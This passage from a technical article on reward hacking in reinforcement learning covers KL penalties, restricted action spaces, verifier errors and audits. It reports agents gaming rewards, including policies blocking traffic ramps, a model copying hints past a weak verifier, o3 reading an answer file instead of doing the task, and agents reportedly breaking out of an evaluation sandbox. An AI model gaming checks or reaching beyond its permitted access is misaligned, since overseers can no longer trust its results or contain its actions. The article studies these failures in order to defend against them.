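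In the example, $m$ is 0.5, so the divergence cannot fall below 0.69 nats. For a single decision, this constant raises the KL curve without changing the best policy. Over several decisions, it penalises entering any state in which the reference assigns low probability to valid commands. This gives the agent an incentive to avoid those states, even when they lead to the right result.

A grammar also blocks useful responses that its designers forgot to include. With only two valid commands, the assistant can't tell the customer that her ticket doesn't allow changes, ask what she meant or pass her to a colleague. Some mistakes that seem to come from a badly trained policy are the best responses the grammar allows, and neither a larger beta nor a better reward will fix them.

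Developers sometimes group open-ended commands into categories to make them easier to analyse. Mu and colleagues grouped coding agents' actions into categories such as inspecting files, modifying them and running commands. By the chain rule, the KL divergence over categories is never larger than the divergence over the commands themselves. An agent that used to edit the source code and now edits the tests could have zero divergence over categories, because both edits count as modifying files.

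### Lists of items

A recommendation policy chooses from a catalogue of films, products or articles. Restricting its output to valid catalogue entries prevents it from inventing items, and if it shows only titles and pictures, none of the wording is its own. But if the proxy reward is the number of clicks, the policy can still learn to exploit other people's wording by favouring articles with misleading headlines.

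Catalogues are also much larger than menus. Choosing one of 1,000 items that are equally likely under the reference policy gives a KL divergence of at most 6.9 nats, but an ordered list of ten has about $10^{30}$ possibilities and a maximum of 69 nats. A reward on the whole list can have errors that checking each item separately would not reveal. For example, each of ten articles about an illness may be reasonable, but a page containing only those articles may alarm the reader.

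In a recommender, the reference policy often reflects what was popular in the past. If it recommends an excellent but obscure book with probability 1 in 100,000, a policy that recommends that book every time has a KL divergence of 11.5 nats from the reference. The KL penalty then discourages the discoveries a recommender is supposed to make, but has little effect on recommendations of popular items that deserve less attention.

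Many systems first use a separate retrieval step to produce a shortlist. With 50 equally likely candidates, the maximum KL divergence for a single choice falls to 3.9 nats, and a person can inspect all 50 for a sample of users. The policy then cannot recommend anything the retrieval step missed. If the system also writes a free-form sentence explaining each recommendation, a reward that depends on that sentence brings back the wording term.

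### Measuring what a restriction gives up

To measure lost expressiveness, Mu and colleagues define an interface's *ceiling* as the best result that any policy could achieve under it, counting both the reward and the KL penalty. For one decision, the ceiling is $\beta\log Z$, the maximum of the penalised objective.

On the airline's three-button menu, with the true rewards and a beta of 0.1, the ceiling is 0.93. Removing the free change raises it to 0.95, because the reference policy no longer puts probability on a worthless option. Removing the explanation instead lowers it to 0.45. Each change removes one button, so the number of options is a poor guide to how a restriction affects the ceiling.

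A trained policy may perform far below its ceiling, which makes quick comparisons misleading. In one of Mu and colleagues' experiments, a web agent that had learned to click one element at a time received extra options for clicking two at once. The ceiling rose slightly, but the agent's success rate fell. After further training with the new options, it did better than before and better than a copy given the same amount of extra training with only the original options.

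They repeated this kind of test with nine interface changes that had initially made the agent worse. After retraining, all seven changes that raised the ceiling led to a better result than the original interface, and the two that lowered it brought no gain. These were small tasks with an exact measure of success. A developer with only a learned reward can't calculate the true ceiling, but can still retrain the policy on each candidate menu before comparing the results, using human judgements or another measure that didn't supply the training reward.

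## Testing a constrained policy for reward hacking

A policy limited to a menu of permitted actions can still hack a flawed reward, even when the menu rules out incoherent text. Researchers have observed this with as few as three actions. A test therefore needs a separate measure of the true reward. It also needs more than one interface, because a trained policy can fail for reasons unrelated to its reward.

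### Nine flawed rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied four simulated environments in which the policy writes no text. Three are the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations that *Correlated Proxies* later reused. The traffic policy sets the acceleration of the autonomous cars. The pandemic policy raises, lowers or keeps the level of social distancing rules each day. The glucose policy chooses an insulin dose every five minutes. The fourth is the Atari game Riverraid, in which the policy flies a plane by choosing among 18 moves.

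They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these environments. Some give the right considerations the wrong weights, some replace or omit a consideration, and one measures the right thing in only part of the environment. For each proxy, they trained policies of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. The table shows whether the true reward fell as the policies grew, and whether it fell suddenly.

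| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost omitted | Yes | Yes |
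| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Medical risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, it fell sharply at a particular model size, where the policy's behaviour also changed. When the proxy was average speed, for example, only the larger policies blocked the on-ramp. Tests on the smaller policies would have given little warning of the drop.

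A "no" in the table doesn't prove that a proxy is safe. When Pan and colleagues varied training length instead of model size, the true reward rose at first and then fell under the Riverraid proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement.

Some of the results also depend on a debatable choice of true reward. The larger glucose policies reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they take the view of a patient who wants to minimise expected cost, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. *Correlated Proxies* reversed the two rewards, using cost as the proxy and health as the true reward. Designers have to decide which of the two they want before a test can show whether the policy has hacked its reward.

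*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recommends revising the reward when a policy raises its score through behaviour that is valid under the scoring rules, and changing the environment when the policy exploits a bug or a missing constraint. Blocking the ramp is valid under the scoring rules, so it calls for a better reward. Some Riverraid policies, however, used a simulator bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting, which calls for fixing the simulator.

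### Three actions in a pandemic

The pandemic policy has only three actions and five levels of restrictions. Its proxy reward covered public health and the economy but omitted political cost. The larger policies learned to tighten restrictions earlier than the smaller ones. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so they did well on everything the proxy measured. However, strict rules imposed while hospitals are still quiet may provoke unrest, a political cost that the true reward included. In the version of the environment used by Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, the omission was large, because the political term has a weight of 10, the same as infections.

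Each of the three actions is appropriate on some days, and the harm came from their timing, so removing one would not solve the problem. A 200-day run allows $3^{200}$, or about $10^{95}$, sequences of actions.

A penalty on each action may be very small for such a change. Suppose that on a quiet day the reference policy raises restrictions with probability 0.01. The trained policy raises them on each of the first four days, from the lowest level to the highest, and then matches the reference for 196 days. Each early increase has a divergence of $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats. The total is 18.4 nats, an average of only 0.09 per day. With beta at 0.05, the penalty for the whole run is 0.92. If the stricter rules add 0.01 a day to the proxy reward, the policy gains almost 2. The penalty applies only to the four early decisions, but their effects last for months. This is the reason for penalising changes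 in the states that a policy visits, as *Correlated Proxies* proposes.

Pan and colleagues tested whether differences in actions could at least reveal a problematic policy. They compared each policy with a smaller one they trusted, measuring how far apart the two action distributions were at points throughout a run. They then took the mean of these distances or their range (the largest minus the smallest). The table gives the probability that a detector ranks a problematic policy above an acceptable one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The mean uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL, and the range uses the Hellinger distance, a similar measure.

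| Task | Policies tested | Mean distance | Range of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic merge, wrong weights | 10 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Traffic merge, speed measured in one place | 16 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Traffic merge, speed instead of commuting time | 23 | 52.7% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost omitted | 13 | 45.2% | 88.1% |

In the pandemic task, the mean correctly ranked 19 of the 42 pairs of problematic and acceptable policies, slightly worse than guessing, but the range worked well and correctly ranked 37. This would be expected if the policies differed mainly on a few important days, although Pan and colleagues didn't test that explanation. The sample was also small, with only six problematic and seven acceptable policies. Neither detector worked on every task, and a developer would not know in advance which one to trust.

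Liu and colleagues had a related problem with a discriminator like the one in *Correlated Proxies*. Its outputs stayed small for every policy they tested in the pandemic and glucose environments, and they couldn't tell whether the policies had stayed within familiar situations or the discriminator had missed rare events.

### Finer control

If limiting actions prevented reward hacking, stricter limits should protect the true reward better. Pan and colleagues tested this in the traffic environment by rounding each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. As they made the steps finer, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant.

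This supports restricting actions, since coarse control preserved more of the true reward while barely reducing the proxy reward. But it is one experiment with one model size, and choosing the best step size required measuring the true reward.

Theory offers only limited support for restricting actions. Skalse and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a finite set of policies has some unhackable proxy, but the designer's own proxy may still be hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line.

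### Hacking in very small problems

The failures in the simulations may have come from neural networks or complicated environments. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, removed both by solving small decision problems with an exact planning method. The problems included grids of up to 14 by 14 squares with five moves, and random environments with two to four actions. Each proxy was a mixture of the true reward and another random reward.

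The true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points. That percentage includes falls of any size. It also depends on the sampled rewards, and a designer's proxy is not random. Still, the result shows that reward hacking can occur without a large action space or a neural network.

In one of their two methods, Karwowski and colleagues increased optimisation by reducing a bonus for random behaviour. This bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a reference that chooses every action equally often. To see why weakening such a penalty can help at first, suppose the airline assistant picks its reply from a menu, and the reference is equally likely to explain the fare rule, promise a free change or send an irrelevant reply.

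| | Explain the rule | Promise a free change | Send an irrelevant reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| True reward | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The reference policy has an average true reward of 0. With beta at 0.3, the best penalised policy reaches 0.39, mostly because it has almost stopped sending irrelevant replies. The true reward drops to 0.27 with beta at 0.1 and is close to zero at 0.01. Once the irrelevant reply is gone, further optimisation can only shift probability between the other two options, which the proxy ranks in the wrong order. Karwowski and colleagues give a geometric version of this explanation. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a boundary of what is possible. The policy then has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

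They also found that these falls were less severe for *myopic* agents, which give little weight to future rewards. *MONA* (2025) uses myopia to counter reward hacking that takes several steps. It trains each action on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The policy then gains nothing from a plan whose purpose the overseer cannot see. It may still hack a single step, but single steps are easier to check when there are few actions to choose from. But the overseer's approval is also a proxy. An overseer who underestimates the political cost of early restrictions would keep approving them.

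The same problem can arise when language-model agents choose among permitted tools. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes "tool-call hacking" by research agents, whose searches and other tool calls affect the information used to calculate their reward.

### Diplomacy and human conventions

An agent with a structured action space can still need a reference policy, even when the scoring rule is sound. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres. On each turn, they simultaneously order their units to hold, move, support or convoy. A unit has 26 valid orders on average, so four units have about 457,000 combinations. All are legal, so the agent can't produce gibberish. But winning almost always requires cooperation, and in the "no-press" version players cannot send messages, so they have to infer one another's intentions from their moves.

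*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) compared several agents trained by self-play. DORA started without human data, while DNVI started as an imitation of human players but trained without a penalty. Both grew worse at predicting human moves as training continued, and both did poorly against six human-like opponents. Starting from a human-like policy was therefore not enough to keep DNVI compatible with human play.

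Their new agent, Diplodocus, used a KL penalty for moving away from a fixed policy that imitated human players. The researchers tested two versions of it, along with the agents DORA and BRBot, in 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, so an equal share of the score is 14.3%. The margins in the table are one standard error.

| Agent | How the other players behaved in training | Average score |
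|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Human-like, but making fewer mistakes | 27% ± 4% |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a wider range of styles | 26% ± 4% |
| BRBot | Almost exactly like the human imitation | 23% ± 4% |
| DORA | Like DORA itself | 13% ± 3% |

After the first turn, Diplodocus penalised its own moves with a coefficient of only 0.0001, so an expected gain of one percentage point in score could outweigh a difference of 100 nats in log-probability, although it considered at most 30 candidate moves. It used coefficients of up to 0.1 when predicting the other players, so the human reference served mainly to predict what people would do. BRBot was trained with no penalty on its own play, and Bakhtin and colleagues say that the tournament results alone do not clearly separate it from Diplodocus. The gap was wider in games against a mixed population of agents, where the two versions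 of Diplodocus scored 28–29% and BRBot scored 18%.

DORA's score against copies of itself was a poor proxy for its score with people. This weakness was not ordinary reward hacking, because the game's score was what the designers wanted. Lewis and colleagues' negotiation agents failed similarly when they moved from a simulated partner to human ones. If a constrained policy will interact with people, its test should include people, or at least partners that played no part in its training.

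### The same decision in a different format

A policy can also fail when its reward and its options are both correct. Mu and colleagues showed this with the small model they had trained to use web pages. Its tasks came from MiniWoB++, a collection of simple browser exercises, and included ticking the right checkboxes and clicking five numbers in order. At each step, the model read a structured description of the page, with separate fields for the instruction, the page state and the available actions. It then answered with a one-letter code for its chosen action.

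The researchers changed how the description presented this information, without changing the information itself or retraining the model. They tested each presentation on the same 576 tasks, none of which they had used in training.

| Presentation | States where the top choice changed | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 85.0% |
| Fields in reverse order | 52.0% | 19.2% |
| Menu formatted as a list | 9.2% | 86.0% |
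| Action codes shifted by one | 27.7% | 57.1% |
| Action codes reversed | 30.0% | 68.2% |
| Action codes shuffled | 25.3% | 67.6% |

Reversing the order of the fields cut success from 85.0% to 19.2%. The researchers held the rewards, the effects of actions and the reference policy fixed, so the best decision in every state stayed the same, which they also confirmed numerically. Shifting the codes changed fewer choices than reversing them but caused more failures, so the damage depends on which choices change, not only on how many.

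These failures were brittleness rather than reward hacking, because the reward was true task success and it fell along with the model's performance. A developer using a separate proxy should therefore check both the proxy and true task success before blaming the reward for a bad result. Training included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1, but this didn't prevent the failures. The penalty applied only under the original presentation, so it didn't directly limit behaviour under other presentations.

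Testing a policy under a single interface is therefore weak evidence of how the same weights will behave under another. A policy could pass with the layout used in training and fail after a routine redesign, or look incompetent only because the test used an unfamiliar layout. The experiment covers one checkpoint of a two-billion-parameter model, and other models may be less sensitive. Mu and colleagues recommend testing several checkpoints and several presentations.

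### A test procedure

1. *Choose the measure of true reward before training.* It should not have supplied the training reward. Human judgements or real outcomes are suitable, and the reference policy's score provides the baseline. With 700 episodes per setting, a fall in success from 85% to 80% is about 2.5 standard errors, so much smaller tests can miss it.

2. *Vary the action space.* Train versions with coarser and finer actions, or with fewer and more options, and compare the proxy and the true reward for each. Keep the full length of an episode, since a policy that behaves well for five decisions may do harm over fifty.

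3. *Vary model size and training time.* Include the size that will be deployed, because the true reward can drop suddenly between one size and the next. Test several checkpoints from each run.

4. *Read whole episodes.* Look at those with the highest proxy reward and those with the largest divergence at any single step.

5. *Change the presentation.* Reorder the fields and options and relabel the actions while keeping their meaning. If the interface will change after deployment, test the new version too.

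| Proxy reward | True reward | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Reward hacking | Correct the reward or remove the harmful option |
| Stays level with finer actions | Falls | The extra freedom affects something that the proxy omits | Use coarser actions or measure what is missing |
| Falls in a new presentation | Falls | Brittleness | Keep the training format or retrain with the new one |
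| Rises | Rises | No hacking in this setting | Test larger models and longer training |

Sometimes a team can measure the true reward for the reference policy but not for the trained one, perhaps because deploying it would be dangerous. A positive correlation between the two rewards is not enough to show that the trained policy is safe. Pan and colleagues found positive correlations in most of the cases where reward hacking occurred. Liu and colleagues sharpen the lower bound from *Correlated Proxies* by calculating the worst change in true reward that is consistent with the correlation:

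$$\text{change in true reward} \;\ge\; r\,p - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - p^2}.$$

Here $p$ is the gain in proxy reward, and $r$ and $\chi^2$ are the correlation and the chi-squared divergence, as before. Changes in both proxy and true reward are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. Suppose $r$ is 0.7 and $p$ is 2. If $\chi^2$ is 5, the true reward has risen by at least 0.69. If $\chi^2$ is 20, it may have fallen by as much as 1.46.

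Liu and colleagues offer a less pessimistic test for cases where the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. They draw 1,000 sets of weights that fit the assumed correlation and calculate the average and spread of the policy's reward across them. They also report which weights produce the worst case, which shows a designer what the proxy is most likely to be missing. Both tests depend heavily on $r$, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it when it is unknown. Their search gave values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

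## Training for checkable answers and tool use

A model that solves maths problems or works in a computer terminal can write any text, but its reward depends only on a small part of that text, such as the final answer, or on the state its commands leave the computer in. Many developers now train such models without a KL penalty, mostly to help them learn better. A check that accepts wrong answers can cause reward hacking with or without a penalty, and the remedies are audits, better checks and tighter permissions.

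### Why recipes dropped the penalty

According to Lambert, developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty to help the models learn, and it is now disappearing from recipes for tool-using agents too. The GLM-5 team removed the penalty so that the model would improve faster. Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. The OLMo-2-7B run with the healthy KL curve also had beta set to zero.

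A penalty can be expensive here because it adds up over long responses. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and diverges by 0.01 nats per token, the total is 100 nats. With beta at 0.05, the full penalty would be 5, while a correct answer earns only 1. (A penalty in the loss is weaker than this, because it charges each token only for its own divergence.)

The penalty also has less reward hacking to prevent. Lambert says that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. A reward model may score a strange response far above any good one, whereas a pass-or-fail check gives an answer that cheats the same reward as a correct one. Dropping the penalty can still hurt performance. In the maths experiments by Yao and colleagues, the largest model solved more test problems with a well-placed penalty than with none.

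In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained open models to do terminal tasks such as repairing software or searching logs. Their 9-billion-parameter model improved from 49.4% to 65.6% on the Terminal-Bench Lite benchmark, but training runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. Lambert, a co-author, reports that a small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe has no KL penalty (beta = 0). He gives no figures for this comparison.

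The team stabilised training in other ways, by sampling more attempts at each task, computing the model's final layer at higher precision and making the sandboxes more reliable. Better sandboxes alone could determine whether a run collapsed at 300 steps or trained smoothly to 1,000.

These fixes address a mismatch between the policy that generates the text and the policy being trained, which a penalty towards the reference model doesn't correct. One program generates the agent's responses and another updates its weights, and the two can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. In a long task, the weights may also change before the agent has finished. Lambert says that instability grew beyond ten turns and was absent below five. The recipe therefore uses a trust region around the policy that generated the text, leaving a token out of the update if its two probabilities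 differ by more than 0.1. The threshold applies to the absolute difference, so a token with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.003 still counts, although one is three times the other.

### Staying close without a penalty

A policy trained without a KL penalty can still stay close to its starting point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on new tasks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on maths, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. The reinforcement learning runs used a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty.

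The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared their skill on the new task with their scores on unrelated benchmarks. As reinforcement learning improved the new skill, the other scores hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar skill but lowered the other scores substantially, with the largest drop after training on maths.

They attribute the difference to the source of the training text. Reinforcement learning reinforces responses that the policy already produces, while supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards text from another source, which may be very different from the model's own even when both are correct. They tested this with a small network that had to label images of digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different policies could be perfect. When they chose labels that gave perfect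 accuracy with the least possible divergence from the original model, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In both the language-model and toy experiments, forgetting depended on the distribution that the model learned, and on-policy training favoured one close to the original.

Lambert cites a related result on visual navigation. Researchers trained models with directions such as "north", then tested them with directions such as "left". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3%.

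This evidence concerns forgetting and generalisation, not reward hacking. The KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit task, but only 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues also put the starting model first in the divergence. That order penalises new behaviour only lightly, so a policy could have a small divergence from its starting point while cheating half the time.

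### A pass-or-fail reward

If a verifier gives 1 to responses that it accepts and 0 to all others, the best penalised policy multiplies the reference probability of every accepted response by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, before rescaling. For two accepted responses,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)\,e^{1/\beta}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)\,e^{1/\beta}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}.$$

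Beta cancels, so accepted responses keep their relative probabilities. Only the total probability of acceptance depends on beta. If the reference policy's responses pass with probability $a$, the best penalised policy's responses pass with probability

$$\frac{a\,e^{1/\beta}}{a\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - a}.$$

For example, the reference model might solve a programming problem correctly with probability 0.3, write a wrong program that passes the tests with probability 0.1, and write a program that fails them with probability 0.6.

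| | Reference | Beta = 1 | Beta = 0.5 | Beta = 0.2 | Beta = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 48.3% | 62.3% | 74.2% | 75% |
| Accepted but wrong | 10% | 16.1% | 20.8% | 24.7% | 25% |
| Rejected | 60% | 35.6% | 16.9% | 1.0% | 0% |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

At every beta, a quarter of the accepted programs are wrong. Training still helps because it makes correct programs much more common, but it also makes wrong programs that pass more common, and these are harder to notice than the failures they replace. A larger beta reduces the number of wrong programs that pass only by keeping more of the failures.

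The same property gives some protection against rare exploits. A correct program with a reference probability of 0.3 remains 3,000 times as common as a cheat with a reference probability of 0.0001, however small beta is. But if a reward model overrated the cheat, a small beta could make the cheat the most common response.

The protection disappears when correct answers are also rare. Suppose 1% of the programs a model writes are wrong but pass the check. If 30% are correct, about 3% of accepted programs are wrong. If the problem is so hard that only 0.3% are correct, the figure is 77%. Hard problems therefore need the most careful checks.

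The share of passing programs that are wrong can also grow across a set of problems while staying constant on each one. Suppose that on half the problems, which are easy, 90% of programs are correct and no wrong ones pass. On the other half, 1% of programs are correct and 4% are wrong but pass. Before training, about 4% of all passing programs are wrong. After training with a very small beta, every program passes, and 40% are wrong. Overall correctness still rises, from 45.5% to 60%, so both the reward curve and a test of average quality would look good.

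### When the wrong share grows

The fixed ratio describes the optimum with a KL penalty. Without the penalty, training can change the mix of correct and wrong responses on a single problem. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) worked out when wrong responses become a larger share of those accepted. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response and that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps.

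Let $q$ be the wrong share. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which the model's weights should move to raise the log-probability of correct, accepted but wrong, and rejected responses, respectively. The wrong share grows exactly when

$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N) \;+\; q\,\|s_H-s_G\|^2 \;>\; 0.$$

The first term, called leakage, is positive when learning to prefer correct responses over rejected ones also makes wrong accepted responses more likely relative to correct ones. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, because more common errors make up more of the rewarded samples. Errors can therefore reinforce themselves, although negative leakage may outweigh this effect.

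In the simplest case, a problem has one response of each kind and training can adjust each response's score separately. The first term is then −1 and the second is $2q$, so the wrong share grows if more than half of the accepted responses are wrong. The table shows this case until the verifier accepts 99% of responses, and compares it with the best penalised policy at the same acceptance rate. Reaching that rate with the penalty requires a beta of 0.2.

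| | Correct | Accepted but wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with mostly correct passes | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| With a KL penalty | 74.2% | 24.7% | 1.0% |
| Without a penalty | 95.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Start with mostly wrong passes | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| With a KL penalty | 24.7% | 74.2% | 1.0% |
| Without a penalty | 4.0% | 95.0% | 1.0% |

Without a KL penalty, whichever kind of accepted response is more common, correct or incorrect, comes to dominate. The penalty slows this down, which helps when most accepted responses are incorrect and hurts when most are correct. In the second run without a penalty, the share of correct responses rises from 10% to about 12.5% before falling, so an early checkpoint would look reassuring.

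Language models share weights between responses, so leakage can be positive and errors can spread even from a minority. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness kept rising along with the reward when the initial wrong share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell throughout when it was 50%.

They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so copying the hint earned the full reward. Before reinforcement learning, they used supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of correct examples, wrong examples that the verifier would accept, and examples it would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.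 They built the task to make cheating easy, so these figures show how large the gap between reward and correctness can be, not how often it occurs.

### What the verifier's records can't show

Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee finding such errors from the training logs if the verifier's verdicts are the logs' only information about correctness.

Suppose two airlines train identical agents to rebook passengers. Both use a check that passes if the passenger ends up with a seat on the new flight. One airline allows free changes and the other doesn't, but neither the prompts nor the check reflect this. If the agents start making free changes, their rewards, responses, gradients and KL curves will all match, so no one could tell from the logs, however long, that one agent is breaking its airline's rules.

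The same argument applies to correcting the errors. Suppose the verifier accepts some correct responses and some wrong ones, and in a second case the correct responses are wrong and the wrong ones correct. The verifier's records are the same in both cases, so an automatic correction based only on those records would change the policy in the same way. A change that made errors less common in the first case would make correct responses less common in the second.

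These results rule out guarantees, but a method could still succeed without one. Someone who knows the fare rules and reads the transcripts has information that the verifier lacks. But a KL penalty uses only the policy and the reference model, so it cannot supply that information.

The penalty can limit the size of the change. Moya and colleagues show that if a policy starts at the reference and follows the exact gradient, the KL divergence $K$ never exceeds $(1-p_0)/\beta$, where $p_0$ is the initial acceptance rate. The probability of an accepted error can then change by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, by the Pinsker bound. With $p_0 = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the first bound allows a divergence of up to 3 nats. The second bound is then about 1.22, which is uninformative because a probability cannot change by more than 1.

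Even a tight KL limit does not distinguish between reducing errors and adding them. If a quarter of the reference's responses are wrong, a policy with 5% wrong responses and a policy with 50% wrong both have a KL divergence of 0.144 nats from the reference. If the verifier accepts everything and the developers have already reached 5% by other means, continued training with the penalty pulls the policy back towards 25%, because every response earns the same reward.

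Gradient regularisation worked well on maths scored by a judge model, but in principle it has the same limitation because it also uses only the reward. In one simulation by Moya and colleagues, it allowed accepted errors to become more common.

### What audits add

Developers can estimate what share of accepted responses are wrong by auditing a modest random sample for correctness. If 75 of 300 audited responses are wrong, the estimated share is 25%, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Developers can repeat the audit at several checkpoints and stop training before correctness falls.

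Moya and colleagues also use audits to change the direction of training. Let $g$ be the gradient of the verifier's reward and $h$ the gradient of the probability of the audited errors. Moving against $h$ makes those errors less common, but may also make correct responses less common. So they first remove the part of $h$ that points along $g$:

$$\text{update} = g - \lambda\left(h - \frac{g\cdot h}{\|g\|^2}\,g\right).$$

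The correction is at right angles to $g$, so it doesn't change how fast acceptance grows at that moment. Every accepted response is either correct or wrong, so any probability the correction takes from accepted errors goes to accepted correct responses. The coefficient $\lambda$ has to be large enough to outweigh the verifier's push towards errors.

In the digit task, this raised correctness to 97.2% when the researchers audited every accepted response and to 95.2% when they audited a quarter. Partial audits can work because errors in different responses often have the same cause. Here, most came from copying the hint, so the audited errors were similar to the rest. Rare and varied errors would be harder to correct from a small sample. The proof assumes that audits cover every error the policy makes and that the labels are correct.

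Repairing the verifier may take less work than auditing throughout training. Ivison and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to review the 14,601 terminal tasks they had generated. It classified 76.4% of the verifiers as too weak to ensure a correct solution, found answers or tests in files the agent could access in another 10.9% of tasks, and found no problem in only 7.7%. The same model then repaired most of the flawed tasks.

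The 9-billion-parameter model scored 65.6% on Terminal-Bench Lite after training on the repaired set, compared with 59.8% after training on the original set. The gain on the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, from 27.3% to 29.6%, was about the size of the measurement error. Training on the original tasks also improved the model a good deal, so weak checks did not prevent learning, but they make a higher reward harder to interpret. Some of the reward lost with the small KL penalty could have come from weak checks, although Lambert doesn't say which version of the tasks that comparison used.

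### Limiting what an agent can reach

An agent with a command line has a nearly unlimited action space, and some of its actions can affect the check. It might read a file that contains the answer or edit the program that measures its success. Developers can prevent this by limiting which files its commands can read and change, without restricting the text the agent writes.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as analysing logs, training a small classifier and speeding up a program. The instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring. In one task, the agent had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain identifiers. OpenAI's o3 instead found a nearby metadata file that listed the answers and copied them. The submission was correct, so checking only the final answer would have given it full marks.

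Thaman then made four changes to the environments, separately and together. The table gives the percentage of runs with an exploit, averaged over all models.

| Change | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomised intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Reduced file access | 4.1% |
| Protected evaluation files and strict output checks | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

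Task success barely changed, from 83.2% before the four changes to 82.8% with all of them in place. With reduced file access, the agent had a read-only folder with the inputs it needed, a submission folder and a scratch folder. Everything else near the task, including the metadata, was removed. This change alone blocked more than a third of the exploits. If the four changes had worked independently, they would have left an exploit rate of about 1.3%, and the actual rate was slightly lower.

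Some of this reduction follows from the definition of an exploit, because reading the metadata counts as one and an agent can't read a file that isn't there. The experiment also tested models that were already trained, so it doesn't show what a policy would learn from long training in the restricted environment. Some of the smaller figures need caution too. Thaman reports an exploit rate of 0.4% for one model on one group of tasks, which would require more than 200 observations, but the described design provides fewer than 100. The overall reduction from 6.5% to 0.8% is much too large to depend on such details.

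Harder versions of the tasks offered the same opportunities to cheat but required more honest work, with a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Exploit rates rose for every model, including from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which making correct answers rarer raised the share of passes that came from cheating. A low exploit rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low on harder ones.

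DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, also cheated far more than DeepSeek-V3, which was trained from the same base and cheated in 0.6% of runs. The rest of their post-training also differs, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

An agent's actual action space can also be larger than its developers intended. According to the evaluation organisation METR (August 2026), supposedly isolated OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July 2026.

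### Separating the verifier from the agent

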